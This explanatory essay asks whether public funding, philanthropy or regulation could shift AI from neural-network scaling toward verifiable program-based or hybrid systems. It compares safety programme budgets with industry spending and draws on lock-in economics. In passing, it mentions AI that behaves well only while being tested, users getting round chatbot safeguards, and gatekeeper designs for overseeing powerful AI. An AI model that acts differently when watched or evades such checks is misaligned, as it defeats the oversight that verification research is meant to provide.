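# Whether funders and governments can shift which AI paradigm dominates

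## What would count as shifting the dominant kind of AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work people do by thinking, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or planning a route. Researchers have taken two broad approaches. Program-based AI puts its knowledge or decisions in explicit programs, rules or models that people and software can inspect and check. The other approach uses a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights against examples until the answers come out right. Neural-network scaling means improving AI by training and running larger networks with more computing power and data. It produced the large language models (LLMs) behind today's chatbots. Hybrid systems, also called neurosymbolic, combine neural networks with explicit programs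 or logical reasoning.

Most of the money in AI goes into scaling. Some researchers think program-based AI would be safer and hope that public funding, philanthropy or law could make it dominant. Whether that can work depends a good deal on what "dominant" means.

### One task, done twice

Take the addition of two binary numbers. A readable program does what children learn at school, starting from the lowest digit and carrying:

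```
out, carry = [], 0
for a, b in zip(x, y):          # lowest digit first
    out.append((a + b + carry) % 2)
    carry = (a + b + carry) // 2
```

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, trained a small neural network on the same task from examples alone. The network processes its input one step at a time and passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Its weights look random, and reading them would not reveal a carry. But when the researchers plotted about 10,000 hidden states, they found four tight clusters, one for each combination of the output bit and the carry bit. Their method, MIPS, replaces such clusters with exact bits or integers, tabulates how these change from step to step, searches for the shortest formula that fits the table and outputs the result as Python code.

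MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, while GPT-4 Turbo, an LLM asked to write programs from examples, solved 30. The tasks all involved short lists of whole numbers, and the researchers had already dropped any that the network failed to learn perfectly, so MIPS failed about half the time even on simple tasks. Networks also don't always learn the method a person would choose. A person can write one line of code to find the remainder of a + b after division by 113. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) recounts how Nanda and colleagues took apart a small network trained on that kind of sum and found that it turned both numbers into waves of various frequencies and combined them with trigonometric identities.

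### What a proof covers

The attraction of the readable version is that someone can prove it correct. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or design meets a written specification; *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) puts it more exactly, as a proof of a property against a formal model of a program running in some environment. For the adder the proof is short. At each position i there are only eight combinations of the two input digits and the incoming carry, and in all eight

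a_i + b_i + c_i = s_i + 2c_{i+1},

where s is the output digit and c the carry. Multiply each line by 2^i, add up all n positions, and the carries in the middle cancel:

A + B = S + 2^n · c_n.

Eight cases settle the matter for numbers of any length. A test of the network covers the sums that somebody tried.

The last term is the carry out of the top digit, and the program above throws it away. If the specification asks for an output as long as the inputs, ignoring overflow, the program is provably correct even though it gives 0000 for 1111 plus 0001. If the person who wrote the specification wanted the true sum, the proof is still sound, but the specification is wrong.

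The model of the environment can also fail. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the underlying hardware.

Both gaps matter more as proofs take less work to write. *Pre-QED* (2026) reports that verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took roughly twenty person-years, whereas LLM agents now write proofs that an independent checker accepts or rejects. The paper also warns that a "verified" label on a software library may rest on a theorem about a single sequence of calls to it. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, the proofs cover only the specification. An AI assistant wrote the code, and nobody proved that it follows the specification.

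### Four things a shift could mean

The dominant paradigm is the approach that receives most investment and talent and produces the most capable general systems. Wide use also matters, but it is a poor measure on its own. Engineers routinely write formal specifications for aircraft controllers, robots and medical devices, and explicit programs have remained dominant by a count of running software, but they have lost the lead in general capability and the money and researchers that go with it.

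People who hope for a shift may have any of four outcomes in mind.

| Outcome | What happens | How one would know |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Program-based AI becomes the general approach | The most capable general systems are program-based, and most money and researchers have moved to them |
| Shared field | Neural networks and explicit programs share the work inside hybrids | Leading systems would fail without their explicit part |
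| Sector hold | Program-based AI keeps or wins certain sectors | Buyers or regulators in those sectors accept little else |
| Checked output | Neural networks stay dominant but have to produce programs that a separate tool verifies | A program with a proof does the job, and a network wrote both |

Replacement changes the dominant paradigm by any definition. A sector hold and checked output leave it unchanged, though either might bring much of the safety people want. The shared field is harder to classify. DARPA, the US defence research agency, says on the page for its *CLARA* research programme that industry's main approach is to add reasoning components to an LLM, which gives weak assurance. DARPA is instead seeking hybrids in which the two parts are tightly integrated and come with proofs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind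 paper, counts LLMs that call outside tools as part of the current paradigm. An LLM that sends a hard question to a theorem prover is therefore a weak hybrid by DARPA's account but part of the current paradigm by DeepMind's. A fair test is to remove the explicit reasoning component. If the system still does nearly everything it did before, the field is not shared.

Checked output is the outcome with the most recent progress. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) says that the frontier models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. It explains that LLMs suit the work because they can keep proposing proofs, which are often wrong, while a conventional checker rejects the bad ones. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the word "vericoding" for having AI generate and repair the specification, the program and the proof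 that connects them. The specification is the weak point in this approach, because a checker cannot tell whether it describes what somebody wanted. The approach is also far from normal practice. *Neuro-Formal Verification* notes that developers have stuck with review and testing for code that ships, which cost less.

### Why anyone would want a shift

The usual way to check an AI system before release is to try to make it misbehave. Dalrymple and colleagues object that finding failures this way cannot show that none remain. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A system that can recognise a test might also behave well only while it is being tested. They draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the collapse rate below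 0.4% per decade.

They propose "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least gives a sound bound on the probability that it fails to. The adder needed very little of this because its specification mentions only inputs and outputs. But the specification for a machine that synthesises DNA to order would forbid sequences useful for making pathogens or toxins. Whether a sequence is useful for that depends on biology, so the proof needs a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

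Dalrymple and colleagues say explicitly that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A proof covering n steps then gives real-world safety with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over a thousand steps, that bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world and theirs at least writes them down, and that an AI capable of carrying out elaborate dangerous plans would itself show that accurate modelling is possible. The second reply seems weaker, because it shows only that accurate models can exist, perhaps inside a neural network, while the framework requires models that people can audit. They concede that readability and accuracy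 may conflict when the model has to cover human behaviour. They suggest that the model allow a whole set of possible behaviours and that the verifier check each one. This avoids false precision, but presumably means that fewer actions can be proved safe.

Little of this is an argument for replacing neural networks, because the framework doesn't specify how developers should build the AI at its centre. That AI can remain an unreadable network as long as its actions pass through a gatekeeper, a checked system that lets a powerful AI act only when its output comes with evidence of meeting the safety specification. The paper lists replacing networks with verifiable software as a complementary approach, and gives a reason to expect the gatekeeper to be easier to build in many cases. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so developers may be able to write a readable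 model of a domain even when they can't write a readable program that is expert in it. Dalrymple works at ARIA, the British research agency whose Safeguarded AI programme set out to build such a gatekeeper.

Any precaution carries a safety tax, the extra cost or lost performance of choosing the safer system, and developers are tempted to skip the precaution when the tax is high. Dalrymple and colleagues expect their proposal's tax to fall over time because later systems could reuse earlier specifications and proof methods. This depends on specifications carrying over from one system to the next, which looks more likely for a narrow job such as DNA screening than for a general assistant.

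*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes that governments and funders influence the order in which technologies arrive, delaying those that add risk and advancing those that reduce it. The paper uses low-emission energy as its model. Nielsen (2024) traces the term "differential technology development" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg, a co-author of the 2022 paper, distinguishes safety technologies, which modify the risky thing (carbon capture at a power station), from defensive ones, which limit its harm without changing it (seat belts), and from substitutes, which do the same job at less risk (solar power for coal).

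To replace the dominant kind of AI, program-based AI would have to be a substitute for it, whereas a gatekeeper is closer to a safety technology. This difference matters because Sandberg thinks the strategy works best when the safer technology acts directly on the problem and builds on an existing technical core. He expects it to do worse with general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to foresee, and in contests where one side's gain is another's loss. A rival general approach to AI faces both difficulties. Sandberg's advice for AI is to speed up safety methods relative to capabilities. Sandbrink and colleagues offer the idea as one perspective among several, and not as a replacement for broader governance.

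### The assumption that scaling will continue

Google DeepMind, by contrast, plans its safety work on the assumption that the current paradigm will remain the dominant way to increase AI capability for the foreseeable future. Shah and colleagues define that paradigm as learning and search that use growing amounts of computing power and data, and better algorithms. They say the assumption would be wrong if progress stalled or a new paradigm took over, and they argue against both possibilities.

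They see no sign that more inputs will stop producing more capability, and they cite past trends as evidence. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, while the amount needed to reach a given performance in language halved roughly every eight months. They also cite an outside study that found a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's looks technically feasible by 2030.

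They make three further claims against a takeover. First, the dominant kind of AI has a head start in capital and expertise, because companies have built data centres for it and universities and employers have trained a workforce for it. Economists call the extreme case lock-in, where an early lead makes a technology hard to displace even by one that might have been better. Second, continued progress weakens the case for spending on anything else, since an unproven approach is riskier, takes longer and could devalue what companies have already built. Third, there is no mature rival. They give examples of rivals whose success would overturn the assumption, and one is AI that makes minimal use of learning, which is close to pure program-based AI.

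They acknowledge that rising costs could make a cheaper paradigm attractive, that there have been many paradigm shifts before, and that another would force them to rethink their plans fundamentally. Their reasoning is also partly pragmatic, since a developer has to prepare for the systems it is actually building. Even so, their argument against replacement in the next few years is strong. It is much weaker against the other outcomes. An LLM that writes verified programs fits DeepMind's definition of the current paradigm, and they also call applying formal methods to AI a worthwhile longer-term bet. Their claims about a takeover also describe what developers and investors will do under current incentives, which a funder or government would be trying to change.

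Funders and governments can try to shift the dominant kind of AI in three ways. Grants can pay for research on program-based AI or checking tools before anyone is ready to buy the results. Governments can buy systems that meet a stated standard of proof, which gives suppliers a paying customer. Regulators can require some form of checking before AI is sold or used, at least where failure would be dangerous.

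## How do safety programmes compare in size with industry spending?

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* has £59m to spend on tools for proving that software and control systems meet their specifications. In 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend more than $700bn on long-lived assets (capital expenditure, or capex), mainly data centres and chips. The companies' spending is far larger, but it is for different things, and developing a rival to neural-network scaling would not require everything they are buying.

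### Public money

ARIA is building an open-source toolkit that lets fleets of AI agents write software and prove that it is correct. It has reallocated the budget and now gives £22m to eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure.

In the United States, DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme (ANSR) tests whether deeply integrating neural networks with explicit reasoning produces systems that cope with unfamiliar situations and supply evidence that people can trust them. Defense Department budget estimates, reproduced in Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War*, give ANSR $9.6m in fiscal year 2023, $14m in 2024, $19m in 2025 and $4m in 2026, or about $47m in total. Forecast International attributes the drop in 2026 to a reshuffle of budget lines and, probably, the programme nearing its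 end.

CLARA, DARPA's newer programme for hybrids that come with proofs, offers small awards of at most $2m per team over two years, according to DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). That covers a feasibility study and then a proof of concept. Teams may use neural networks, including LLMs, but they must pay for computing out of the award, and DARPA doesn't expect to give them access to a model. DARPA hasn't fixed the number of awards. One applicant asked whether to expect 4, 8 or 16, and 16 awards at the cap would total $32m.

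The same department has been willing to pay much more for neural networks. Forecast International reports that in 2025 its digital and AI office signed a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200m, then equivalent contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI. The ceiling on each is more than four times what ANSR received in four years. In 2018 DARPA committed a larger sum, $2bn, to a campaign called AI Next, though new kinds of AI algorithm were only one of its aims.

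Britain's Alignment Project has £27m for about 60 projects, or about £450,000 each, and also offers researchers computing and mentoring. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* describes the project's subject as making advanced AI systems act as intended. In practice that mostly means neural networks, so little of the £27m counts as money for program-based AI. ARIA is one of the project's many backers, so adding its budget to the project's might count some money twice.

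The AI package in the UK's October 2026 budget is more than ten times the size of ARIA's programme. techUK's *Budget Bytes* puts it at over £700m, with more than £415m of that for security. But HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists no item specifically for program-based AI or formal verification. The closest is a purchasing scheme that covers AI assurance among other things. The biggest security items are £165m for defence against biological threats and an extra £120m for the AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before their release. That increase is twice the size of ARIA's programme, and Pinsent Masons, a law firm, records a pledge of £240m to the institute in an earlier spending review. Professional Security's *Budget comments* adds £40m for a unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. So most of the safety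 money in this budget will go on monitoring neural networks and limiting the damage they do, on the assumption that they will remain dominant.

Even gifts from industry can be larger than the public programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200m in credits for using their models, more than three times ARIA's £59m.

### Private money

Some private investors fund verification. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, reports that Sequent, a London start-up, raised $2.2m for a tool that searches for mathematical proofs that software obeys its safety rules. Sequent's funding does not indicate the field's total, because it is one small company in a field that also includes Harmonic and Axiom, which work on machine-checked mathematics, and Ndea and Symbolica, which have pursued program synthesis and symbolic methods.

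Larger sums have gone to companies that question some part of scaling without being program-based. Poetiq (2026) announced a first round of $45.8m for a system that builds specialised agents from other companies' LLMs. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports $180m for Flapping Airplanes, which hopes to find new ways of learning that need far less data. For comparison, Discovery Loop raised $1.2bn in its first round, according to UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google’s former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion*. Jeff Dean set up the company with other former Google researchers to have AI work on problems in machine learning, science and engineering.

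### An hour of capex

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collects the four big companies' guidance after their third-quarter results. Amazon expects to spend about $220bn in 2026, Alphabet $195bn to $205bn, Microsoft $170bn and Meta $135bn to $145bn, for a total of $720bn to $740bn. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, gives the same figures for Amazon and Microsoft. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives a total close to $750bn, too small a difference to matter here.

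The middle of Fitzgerald's range is $730bn, which is $2bn a day or about $83m an hour. ARIA's £59m is about $78m at an assumed $1.33 to the pound. The four companies therefore spend the equivalent of ARIA's whole programme in a little under an hour, and their capex for the year is more than 9,000 times as large.

| Amount | Period | Funder | What the money buys | Equivalent in 2026 capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
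| £59m | Whole programme | ARIA | Safeguarded AI: a proof toolkit and its use in cybersecurity | 57 minutes |
| $46.6m | Fiscal years 2023–26 | DARPA | ANSR: research on hybrids of neural networks and explicit reasoning | 34 minutes |
| At most $2m per award | Two years | DARPA | CLARA: small-scale tests of tightly integrated hybrids | 90 seconds |
| £27m | Total announced at the 2026 AI summit in India | UK government, companies and charities | Alignment Project: some 60 projects, mostly not program-based | 26 minutes |
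| £415m or more | October 2026 budget | UK government | AI security: biosecurity, model testing, cyber defence | 6½ hours |
| About £285m | October 2026 budget | UK government | Other AI items: support for British companies, chip design, adoption, economics | 4½ hours |
| $2.2m | One round, 2026 | Metaplanet, Frachtis | Sequent: software for finding proofs | 95 seconds |
| $45.8m | First round, January 2026 | Venture investors | Poetiq: specialised agents built on others' LLMs | 33 minutes |
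| $180m | One round | GV, Sequoia, Index | Flapping Airplanes: learning from much less data | 2 hours |
| $1.2bn | First round, 2026 | Venture investors, Alphabet | Discovery Loop: AI for research problems | 14 hours |

ARIA, ANSR and sixteen CLARA awards at the maximum amount add up to less than two hours of industry capital spending. Including the missing private figures wouldn't change the comparison much, because even a billion dollars of private investment in program synthesis and verification would equal only half a day of that spending.

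These equivalents also overstate the relative size of the public programmes, because most of the programmes run for several years and the capex figure covers only one. If ARIA spread its £59m evenly over four years, each year's share would equal about a quarter of an hour of capex.

The gap will probably widen next year. Amazon has told investors to expect "meaningfully more" capex in 2027, and Google has told them to expect a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars between them unless something slows the industry down. This is one analyst's guess, and some investors are already uneasy about the spending. If he is right, the four will spend about $114m an hour, and ARIA's programme will equal 41 minutes of their spending.

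### How much of this is research?

A lot of capital spending has nothing to do with making better AI. Amazon spent $78.7bn in the third quarter. By Fitzgerald's count, $51.1bn of that went to its cloud business, AWS, and the rest went to other parts of the company. (He gives AWS's share as over 73%, but his figures make it 65%.) AWS rents out computing for ordinary business software as well as for AI, and much of the AI work is answering customers' requests.

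The assets that companies buy also last for years, while ARIA's grants mostly pay for people's time. Google told investors that 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and forty years.

If all $730bn wears out over six years and only a tenth of the annual cost supports training and research, that tenth is about $12bn a year, or 155 times ARIA's whole programme. A tenth is probably too low, because a single laboratory spends at a rate of nearly $12bn a year.

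The laboratory is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and published a prospectus for its stock-market listing in late October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the $8.95bn that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Serving paying customers took at most $2.38bn, and free access to Claude took perhaps another $0.64bn. That leaves at least $5.93bn, about two-thirds of the total, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The split is partly an estimate, because Anthropic runs its computing as one pool and doesn't disclose how much goes to each use. The same calculation for a year earlier gave $1.2bn, about a fifth as much.

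At that pace, Anthropic spends roughly $1.4m an hour on research computing. ARIA's budget would cover about two and a half days of this, and one CLARA award would cover an hour and a half. Over a year, Anthropic's research computing would cost about 150 times ARIA's entire programme. This comparison is much better than the one with capex, because both sums pay for developing something new. However, it covers only one company and leaves out researchers' pay.

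Adding Anthropic's bill to the capex figure would count many machines twice, because Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its half-year net loss of $80.7bn is also a misleading measure of its research costs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that $72.4bn of the loss is an accounting charge, which arose mainly because Anthropic's rising valuation made its convertible notes and similar instruments worth more to the investors who hold them.

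Computing is also only part of a laboratory's costs. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, a Reuters report, puts Anthropic's operating expenses for 2025 at $12.65bn, of which $7.33bn was for computing and infrastructure. The other $5.3bn went on staff, sales and everything else. OpenAI seems to have spent far more. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, gives OpenAI's 2025 costs as $34bn and its revenue as $13.07bn, but treats these figures as reported and not officially filed. The $34bn covers everything OpenAI does, so it is an upper limit on the company's research spending.

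### What a rival would have to pay for

A program-based system meant to replace neural networks would need general capability, because buyers who can pick any general system will compare it with the best one. Anthropic's finances give some idea of what reaching that level costs. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1bn and, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still held nearly $132bn in cash and short-term investments. The company therefore used less than $10bn of its investors' money in its first five years or so, because customers paid the rest of its bills.

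Ten billion dollars is about 130 times ARIA's programme, but a large government could afford it. A newcomer would probably need more, because Anthropic had a product to sell while it was catching up. A rival that sold nothing until it reached the frontier would have to raise enough to cover all its costs, and Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 alone were higher than its entire net use of investors' money. Keeping up is also getting more expensive. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* cites a *New York Times* tally by which the company's contracts for computing and other infrastructure could total up to $807bn. Some of these run until 2036, and Anthropic can cancel others early, so the figure is a ceiling on future spending and a poor guide to any one year.

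Talent is the other cost that is hard to avoid. Discovery Loop's investors put in $28m for each of its 43 people. At that rate ARIA's budget would pay for a team of three, though part of the $28m will go on computing and few researchers have Dean's reputation. Specialists in formal verification may well cost less, since the big laboratories have not been competing for them in the same way, but that advantage will presumably shrink if AI that writes proofs becomes commercially important. A programme to replace the dominant paradigm would still need people who understand neural networks, if only to judge what a replacement would have to outperform.

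Training offers a rival paradigm its best chance of saving money. A person can write the adding program from the previous section without any training run, and it will run on the cheapest processor. But nobody knows how to write a general system that way, and having a computer search for the program can also be expensive. Companies that promise to learn from far less data have still needed a lot of money to get started. The Decoder reports that Core Automation, whose founder left OpenAI to build models that need a hundredth of the data, is seeking $500m to $1bn. This is only indirect evidence, because neither Core Automation nor Flapping Airplanes is building program-based AI, but it suggests that needing less data doesn't bring research costs down to the size of a government grant.

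Poetiq avoided the cost of training by using models others had trained. It says its team of six took the top score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, within about six months of the company's launch. Customers supply a problem and a few hundred examples, and the system builds an agent on top of whichever LLM they choose. This is a cheap way to reach the frontier, but it depends on somebody continuing to pay for the LLM. A hybrid built this way would add to demand for neural-network scaling.

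That dependence does no harm when the output is checked. The verifier doesn't need general capability, and the work comes in pieces that a grant can pay for. ARIA's £22m for eight projects averages £2.75m each. Verifying seL4, one of the best-known feats of formal verification, took twenty person-years, which would cost £3m at an assumed £150,000 per person per year. An average ARIA grant would almost have covered that manual work, and AI agents that write proofs should make the money go further. If anything, capex helps, because it pays for the models that draft the proofs.

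Much the same is true when a paradigm holds only one sector. A supplier of aircraft controllers or DNA-screening software has to match the alternatives at that job, but not at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry or passing law exams. The cost of proofs depends on the size of the system and its specification.

Tightly integrated hybrids, the kind DARPA wants, are harder to test on a small budget. DARPA distinguishes these from ordinary add-ons by whether explicit reasoning is "in the guts" of the learning system and takes part in its training. A team can reuse existing models as components, but it can't just attach a prover to a finished LLM. It has to do at least some training of its own, and $2m over two years, including computing, will only pay for that on a small scale. CLARA may well show that such hybrids work on narrow tasks, but somebody would have to pay for a much larger training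 run to find out whether they keep working as they grow.

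## Why does money follow the approach that already leads?

Private investors could easily pay for the large training runs that a $2m award can't cover. But they mostly fund neural-network scaling, which gets better and cheaper as more people use it and work on it. Economists have studied this pattern in other industries, in how people choose products and how researchers choose what to work on.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

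W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). People arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Their tastes differ, but each person who adopts a technology makes it more valuable to the next, for example by finding its faults or writing add-ons for it.

Suppose half the users value A at £10 and B at £8, and the other half value them the other way round. Each earlier adopter adds 10p. If n_A people have adopted A and n_B have adopted B, someone who prefers B compares

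8 + 0.1 n_A for A with 10 + 0.1 n_B for B,

and chooses A once its lead, n_A − n_B, exceeds 20. People who prefer A were going to choose it anyway. From then on everybody picks A and the lead can only grow. The same happens in reverse if B gets more than 20 ahead.

Until then the lead moves up or down by one depending on who happens to arrive next, like a running count of heads minus tails. Such a count is certain to pass 20 in one direction or the other eventually, which takes 441 arrivals on average. Because the winning technology depends on the chance order of arrivals, even perfect knowledge of everyone's tastes would not help anyone predict it.

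Reversing A's lead gets more expensive as the lead grows. If A leads by L adopters, a person who prefers A loses 2 + 0.1L by choosing B, so a subsidy must be worth £12 to her when the lead is 100 and £102 when it is 1,000. The total cost grows faster than the individual subsidy because a larger lead also means more people to pay. If a funder pays every newcomer just enough to choose B until B is more than 20 ahead, the total is about £730 from a lead of 100 and about £52,000 from a lead of 1,000, roughly 70 times as much.

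Neither technology is better overall in this example, so it doesn't matter much which one wins. But a small change produces a bad outcome without any luck. Suppose everyone initially values A at £10 and B at £8, and each adopter adds 10p to the value of A if they choose it, or 20p to the value of B if they choose that. The first person picks A, and so does everyone after her. After 100 adopters, A is worth £20 to the next person, while B would have been worth £28 if the same people had chosen it. The claim that program-based AI would have been the better technology with equal investment is of this kind.

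### Is harmful lock-in common?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that early events often affect which technology people use. Sometimes this does no harm, and sometimes people regret the choice later but couldn't have known better at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis call it a market failure only when people could have known they were choosing the worse technology and could have avoided it. They think this is rare and find few convincing examples.

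The best-known candidate for an inferior standard that survived by historical accident is the QWERTY keyboard, which Paul David proposed as an example in 1985. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis reexamined the evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was faster. Much of it came from a poorly documented US Navy trial in which Dvorak himself seems to have been involved, and a more careful government test in the 1950s gave little reason to retrain typists.

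They also argue from theory that if B really is better, somebody can make money by getting it started. In the last example, an owner of B would have to pay the first user £2, the second £1.80 and so on down to 20p for the tenth, or £11 in total. After that, B is as good as A and improves twice as fast. An investor would spend £11 for a share of the later profits. Even if A already had 100 users, the payments would total only £366.

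Venture capital exists to bet on alternatives that might overtake the leading approach, and investors have given hundreds of millions of dollars to start-ups that question some part of scaling. They have given much less to program-based AI, which may just mean they expect it to be worse. This is a serious objection to the idea that neural networks lead only because they got ahead first.

But the argument only works if an owner can collect the later profits, and much of program-based AI consists of published logic and open-source tools. It also assumes that the benefits go to the buyer. If the benefit of a safer system is a lower chance of some disaster, most of it goes to people who never bought the system, so investors will pay too little for it with or without lock-in. I would therefore justify public money by the benefit to those people. That justification holds even if Liebowitz and Margolis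 are right about markets, whereas showing that the market picked the wrong technology would require evidence of how well program-based AI would have done, which nobody has.

### Why research pays better in the leading technology

In Arthur's model, technologies improve simply because people adopt them. The economic theory of directed technical change explains how prices, market size and past progress decide which technology gets researched. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues used this theory in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012) to ask whether a temporary subsidy could permanently move research from dirty to clean energy. Someone who hopes to move AI research to a safer approach faces much the same problem.

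In their model, firms combine a clean input and a dirty one. The elasticity of substitution, written ε, measures how readily firms switch between them when their relative price changes. If ε is 3, a 1% rise in the relative price of the clean input cuts its relative use by about 3%. Each scientist chooses the clean or dirty sector and tries to improve a machine there. If she succeeds, the machine gets better by a fixed percentage and she earns the profit on it for one period. Later scientists in that sector build on her improvement.

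Three things affect how much profit she can expect:

- **Productivity.** A fixed percentage improvement is worth more on a machine that is already good. This favours the leading technology.
- **Price.** The lagging technology produces its output at higher cost, so the output sells for more. This favours the laggard.
- **Market size.** A better machine earns more in a sector where more people use it. When the inputs are substitutes, this favours the leader.

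The first two cancel. Workers can move between sectors, so wages have to be equal, and that requires the laggard's price to be higher by exactly enough to make up for its lower productivity. If A_lag and A_lead are the two productivities and α is the share of machines in production, the laggard's relative price is (A_lag/A_lead)^(−(1−α)). That leaves market size. Users respond to a relative price p by buying p^(−ε) times as much, so the laggard's relative revenue is p^(1−ε). Putting the price into this expression gives

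return to research in the laggard ÷ return in the leader = (A_lag/A_lead)^(−φ), where φ = (1−α)(1−ε).

Acemoglu and colleagues' full equation has two more factors. One is the relative chance of research success in the two sectors, which equals 1 if research is equally hard in both. The other accounts for progress during the current period and changes the result below by only about 3% at the growth rates they assume.

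With their values of α = 1/3 and ε = 3, if the leader is ten times as productive, the laggard's output costs about 4.6 times as much and sells in a hundredth of the quantity, so the laggard earns 4.6% of the leader's revenue. The formula gives the same answer, since φ is −4/3 and 0.1^(4/3) is about 0.046. A scientist who moves to the laggard gives up more than 95% of her expected profit, so a subsidy has to multiply her return about 22 times to make the move worthwhile.

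A funder can therefore roughly estimate the subsidy by comparing the two technologies' sales, without measuring productivity. This gives a finite number for narrow program-based products. Nobody has built a general program-based system, so it has no sales, and the formula gives no finite subsidy.

In the model, all scientists are alike and go where the return is higher, so a subsidy below the required multiple gets none of them to switch. Real researchers have different skills and interests, which is why ARIA and DARPA can attract good teams with fairly small grants. That doesn't mean grants of that size would change what most of the field does.

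### What a temporary subsidy can do

The answer depends heavily on how substitutable the technologies are. The table applies the formula to a tenfold gap, again with α = 1/3.

| ε | How users treat the two inputs | Return to research in the laggard (leader = 1) | Multiple needed to move research | After a temporary subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Complements: more of one is little use without the other | 2.15 | None | No lasting effect, because research goes to the laggard anyway until it catches up |
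| 1.25 | Weak substitutes | 0.68 | 1.5 | Research stays with the former laggard, but use of the old leader keeps growing |
| 3 | Strong substitutes | 0.046 | 22 | Research stays with the former laggard, and use of the old leader stops growing |
| 10 | Very close substitutes | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | As for 3 |

When two products are close substitutes, buyers abandon the weaker one over a small difference in price, which makes the leader hard to challenge. But buyers will abandon the old leader just as readily once the rival is ahead. Revenue then moves to the rival, researchers follow it, and the subsidy can stop. With an elasticity of substitution (ε) of 3, the rival needs to be only about 2% ahead. If buyers are slower to switch, the subsidy can be much smaller, but its results are less complete. This is because better clean technology also makes the economy richer and machines cheaper,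 and some of that gain goes into producing more dirty energy.

The figure of a million is less alarming than it looks, because if one of two near-identical products were ten times as productive, the other would have almost no buyers to begin with. If the laggard instead has 4.6% of the leader's revenue, as before, and ε is 10, the productivity gap is only about 1.7-fold. The subsidy still has to start at about 22 times, but it can end much sooner. Acemoglu and colleagues find a smaller and shorter research subsidy at an elasticity of 10 than at 3 because they start their simulations from the real shares of fossil and non-fossil energy. Clean energy reaches 90% of production in 30 years at an elasticity of 10, but takes more than a century at 3, even if research switches at once.

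Progress in AI is much faster than the 2% a year assumed in the model. Google DeepMind cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language performance halved about every eight months. Improvement at that rate would close a tenfold gap in 27 months, but only if the leader did not improve during that time. In the model it doesn't, because the subsidy draws away every scientist. No grant programme will draw every scientist away from neural networks, and if the leader keeps improving as fast as its rival, the gap never closes and the subsidy never ends.

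Catching up also slows growth for the whole economy, which gets only the weaker technology's slower gains in the meantime. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this slowdown by how long the economy takes to reach the output it would have reached in one five-year period without the policy. For a tenfold gap, their formula gives 15 years if ε is 1.5 and 55 years if it is 3. Delaying the policy lengthens the slowdown because the gap keeps widening.

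They recommend combining the research subsidy with a tax on dirty energy. In one of their simulations, the tax has to start 40 times higher without the subsidy. If that carries over to AI, a government that tried to shift research only by making neural networks more expensive to use would need very harsh measures.

### Evidence from car patents

Acemoglu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that prices redirect research. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins found that new air conditioners mostly got cheaper while energy prices were stable and became more efficient after oil prices rose. Popp found a similar response in American patents for energy-saving inventions from 1970 to 1994.

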